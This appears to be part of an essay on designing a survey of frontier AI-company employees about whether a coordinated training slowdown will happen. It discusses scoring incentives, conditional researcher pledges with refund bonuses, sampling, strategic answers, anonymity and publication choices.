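Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, as varied as possible, and report that groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12 members. They warn that seniority, publications and reputation are very poor guides to who will judge well. People running a slowdown survey shouldn't assume that a chief scientist will forecast better than a mid-level engineer, though the scientist may know more about their own plans.

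The discussion is the hardest part to transfer to AI companies. If employees of rival companies discuss when their companies will stop training, they might create evidence for an antitrust lawsuit. It would be safer to hold separate discussions within each company. A facilitator could then remove confidential plans with a lawyer's help and pass the arguments on to the other companies, though nobody knows how much of the benefit of discussion this would preserve.

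### Paying people to predict one another

If the organisers pay respondents a fixed fee, nobody earns more by thinking harder. But paying for accuracy about the slowdown gives decision-makers a financial reason to prevent it, because under the five conditions any one of three chief executives can make the answer No.

Reciprocal scoring avoids this by splitting forecasters into groups and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to another group's median, rather than to the outcome. If she expects the others to work hard and forecast accurately, her best strategy is to do the same. She can't earn more by causing or preventing a slowdown, as long as the organisers pay her before one could happen.

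Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 prizes for the best Brier scores, a second could win the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the median error was almost the same under both kinds of scoring and clearly lower than in the unrewarded group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, Brier scoring was slightly better.

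This is encouraging, but Lehmann notes that participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they probably trusted to be accurate. Insiders predicting each other might do worse, especially if they settle on an easy answer. If they all expect each other to write 10%, they can all write 10% without thinking and earn the full reward. Karger and colleagues would counter this by recruiting some people known to take the work seriously.

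A bigger difficulty is that reciprocal scoring could discourage insiders from reporting their private information, which is the reason to ask them. Suppose the engineer learns that her company will sign an agreement on Monday, and her own probability jumps to 80%. If she expects the other group's median to be 12%, she will score best by writing 12%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That works for articles but not for a secret that four executives share.

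Scoring insiders on how well they predict one another's forecasts seems more suitable for branches of the tree where they have no secrets, such as how governments would react to an accident. Most of those branches will never happen, so no ordinary score could reward accuracy about them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend this method for similar reasons on topics such as long-range scenarios.

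Peer-prediction methods also compare people's answers with each other, but are designed so that people with unpopular opinions can still score well. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each insider says whether she thinks a slowdown is more than 20% likely and predicts what share of her colleagues will say yes. Insiders earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If 30% say yes when the group expected 15%, those who said yes score well even though they are a minority.

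Honesty is provably each person's best choice if the others are honest and several assumptions hold, but in practice people can often earn as much or more by coordinating on a false answer. Lehmann describes an experiment with a simple peer-prediction game in which players soon learned to do this, while people paid a flat fee were more honest.

Researchers usually tell participants that honesty will earn them the most money and don't explain the scoring, so much of the favourable evidence is about the effect of that assurance rather than the scoring itself. In one experiment, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when the gift was hypothetical, while those who really had to give chose 44%. A third group, whose gifts were also hypothetical, was told that honest answers would pay best and said 47%. The assurance brought hypothetical answers close to real ones, but it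 isn't always true, and AI researchers are more likely than most people to look up the mechanism and notice.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them. These methods also assume that respondents don't care how anyone uses their answers, but people who may lose their jobs or who think AI might kill everyone do care.

On this evidence, the organisers should pay a fixed fee for the slowdown questions and reward accuracy only on the test questions. They should avoid a single large prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives examples of contests in which a forecaster improves her chance of being selected by misreporting, even when her rivals are honest. They should also hide the group's forecast until everyone has answered once. Sempere and Lawsen show that some scoring systems reward copying the crowd's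 forecast over leaving a question blank, which fills the survey with copies.

### Asking for commitments instead

An insider who commits to slowing down if enough others do the same is saying what she would do, rather than how likely she thinks a slowdown is. Her commitment can bring about the slowdown that she would otherwise only be forecasting.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Fifty would stop their work on new capabilities regardless of what anyone else did. Another 150 would stop if at least 100 people did in total, and 300 more would stop if at least 200 did. If people act one by one, the first 50 stop and nobody follows, because the next group would stop only if at least 100 people did. But if everyone can sign a pledge that takes effect only when 400 have signed, all 500 are willing to sign, and the pledge takes effect. An accurate forecaster would say that a large stoppage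 was very unlikely before the pledge existed and very likely afterwards.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes a pledge of this kind. Researchers would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier company signed. They could, for example, take unpaid leave or work only on safety. The paper leaves N and K open and suggests first surveying employees to find out which numbers they would accept. A website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, while showing a running count for each company without naming it.

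Requiring N people at every company makes the pledge fragile. The proposal lists seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each has an 80% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do is 21%. Without the two Chinese companies, it would be 33%.

The proposal describes other obstacles. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse. The organisers would have to check that people work where they claim, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. A commenter doubts that a walkout would slow progress much if capabilities depend mainly on computing power and data.

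A count of signatures on a pledge can't replace a probability estimate. If leaving work for three months would cost a researcher $100,000 and she thinks the pledge has a 1% chance of taking effect, signing has an expected cost of $1,000. Her signature may show sympathy more than willingness to stop work. If the pledge needs only one more signature to take effect, signing costs her the full $100,000 and is much stronger evidence that she is willing. Another researcher may refuse to sign because of her visa, even though she believes a slowdown is 60% likely.

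An assurance contract is a pledge that binds people only if enough others join. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use these contracts, returning everyone's money if a project misses its target. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) explains why good projects still fail under these rules. People who expect others not to contribute may not contribute either, and their expectations can then prove correct.

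In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed fixing this by paying a bonus to people who pledged if the target isn't met. Suppose ten neighbours each value a footbridge at $100, and it goes ahead only if all ten pledge $60. Without a bonus, a neighbour who expects the others to hold back gains nothing by pledging. With a $5 bonus, she gains $5 if the project fails and $40 if it succeeds, so she should pledge regardless of what the others do. If everyone reasons this way, the bridge is built and the organiser never pays the bonus.

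Laboratory experiments support the idea. In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found that bonuses made projects succeed more often, and that offering them only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone. In a summary of this research, Cason and colleagues say that early bonuses nearly doubled the success rate at very low cost.

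In a later experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), owners each decided whether to sell an asset to a project that needed several sellers. Those who held out could earn more if enough others sold, which makes this experiment closer to the situation of AI companies. By the second half of the sessions, bonuses had raised total sales by 35%, and the project reached its threshold nearly twice as often.

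In crowdfunding, however, the site can collect the money once a project reaches its target. Nobody can force researchers to keep a pledge to stop work for three months. If a fund offered $500 to everyone who signed a pledge that failed, some people would sign for the money and go to work anyway if the pledge succeeded. The bonus solves the problem of getting signatures but leaves compliance, a separate step in the tree, as uncertain as before.

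A survey could use the idea without asking anyone to sign. It could ask each researcher for the smallest number of colleagues whose participation would persuade her to stop work. Adding up the answers, as in the example of the 1,000 researchers, would show whether a pledge had any chance and which N to choose. The answers would probably be too optimistic, like most predictions people make about their own good behaviour. The survey could also ask executives which rivals would have to slow down before they did, though lawyers might object because conditional promises between companies are close to an agreement to slow down.

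### Who answers

The people easiest to recruit are those who signed the July letter, but they are a small minority. They made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% overall, according to a 28 July count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). These shares are approximate because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

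Suppose signatories give the slowdown a 30% chance on average, everyone else gives it 8%, and the average for all employees is about 9%. A survey in which half the respondents had signed would produce an average of 19%. The organisers should therefore invite a random sample from each company, record who signed the letter and weight the answers accordingly. They should also follow up with people who don't reply, because employees who dismiss the idea of a slowdown are the least likely to respond.

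Averaging all employees' estimates may not give the best forecast, because a few people in legal, policy and computing departments may know far more about permission, negotiations and training schedules than hundreds of engineers do. It would make sense to report their estimates separately, provided the group is large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

### Strategic answers and leaks

A respondent who wants a slowdown has a reason to exaggerate its chances if she thinks a high published figure will encourage companies to join, and one who opposes it has a reason to say 0%. Reporting the median instead of the average limits the effect of a few such answers. In a group of 21, a person who changes her answer from 10% to 99% raises the average by more than four percentage points but usually barely moves the median. The median offers no protection if half the group is exaggerating.

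The organisers could measure advocacy in the answers by dividing respondents at random into two groups. They would promise to keep one group's answers sealed until the question resolves and to publish the other group's median within a month, and they would have to keep both promises. If the sealed group's median is 8% and the other's is 25%, and both groups are large, much of the gap is probably advocacy.

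Anonymity should make insiders more willing to take part. A 28 July copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names from the public list, even though the letter's requests were mostly uncontroversial. An insider's probability that her employer will break an agreement is much more sensitive than her support for that letter.

Code names aren't enough protection if someone keeps a list linking them to real people. A court might order the organisers to hand over the list, so they should destroy it as soon as they have matched the answers from both rounds. They also shouldn't publish results for small groups, since colleagues could easily identify the only three policy lawyers at a company. And they should never ask for the confidential facts behind an estimate. A forecast that draws on a company's unannounced plans could be valuable to investors.

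Some figures may leak anyway, which can have the same effect as publishing them. If a newspaper obtains only the most pessimistic company's median, that company's rivals will react to that number instead of the one the organisers had planned to release.

### Whether to publish

In the example of three companies, a commitment to accuracy doesn't settle whether the organisers should publish 0.8% or 72.9%. If they decide after seeing the answers, they can pick the figure that suits their politics and defend it as an honest forecast. They should therefore announce in advance what they will publish and when.

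Keeping everything secret would avoid influencing the companies, but governments and the public would learn nothing. Delaying publication for a long time has much the same drawback. Publishing only the answers to question 1 would be simple, but the number might no longer be accurate once people had read it.

The best compromise is probably to publish the spread of answers to every question, with no headline figure. Readers could then see, for example, that insiders expect a slowdown to fail if companies doubt one another and to succeed if they don't. This might give the companies more confidence, or it might show them that each is waiting for the others. The organisers could get some warning of the effect of publishing by first asking a few respondents how likely the slowdown would be if everyone saw the full results.
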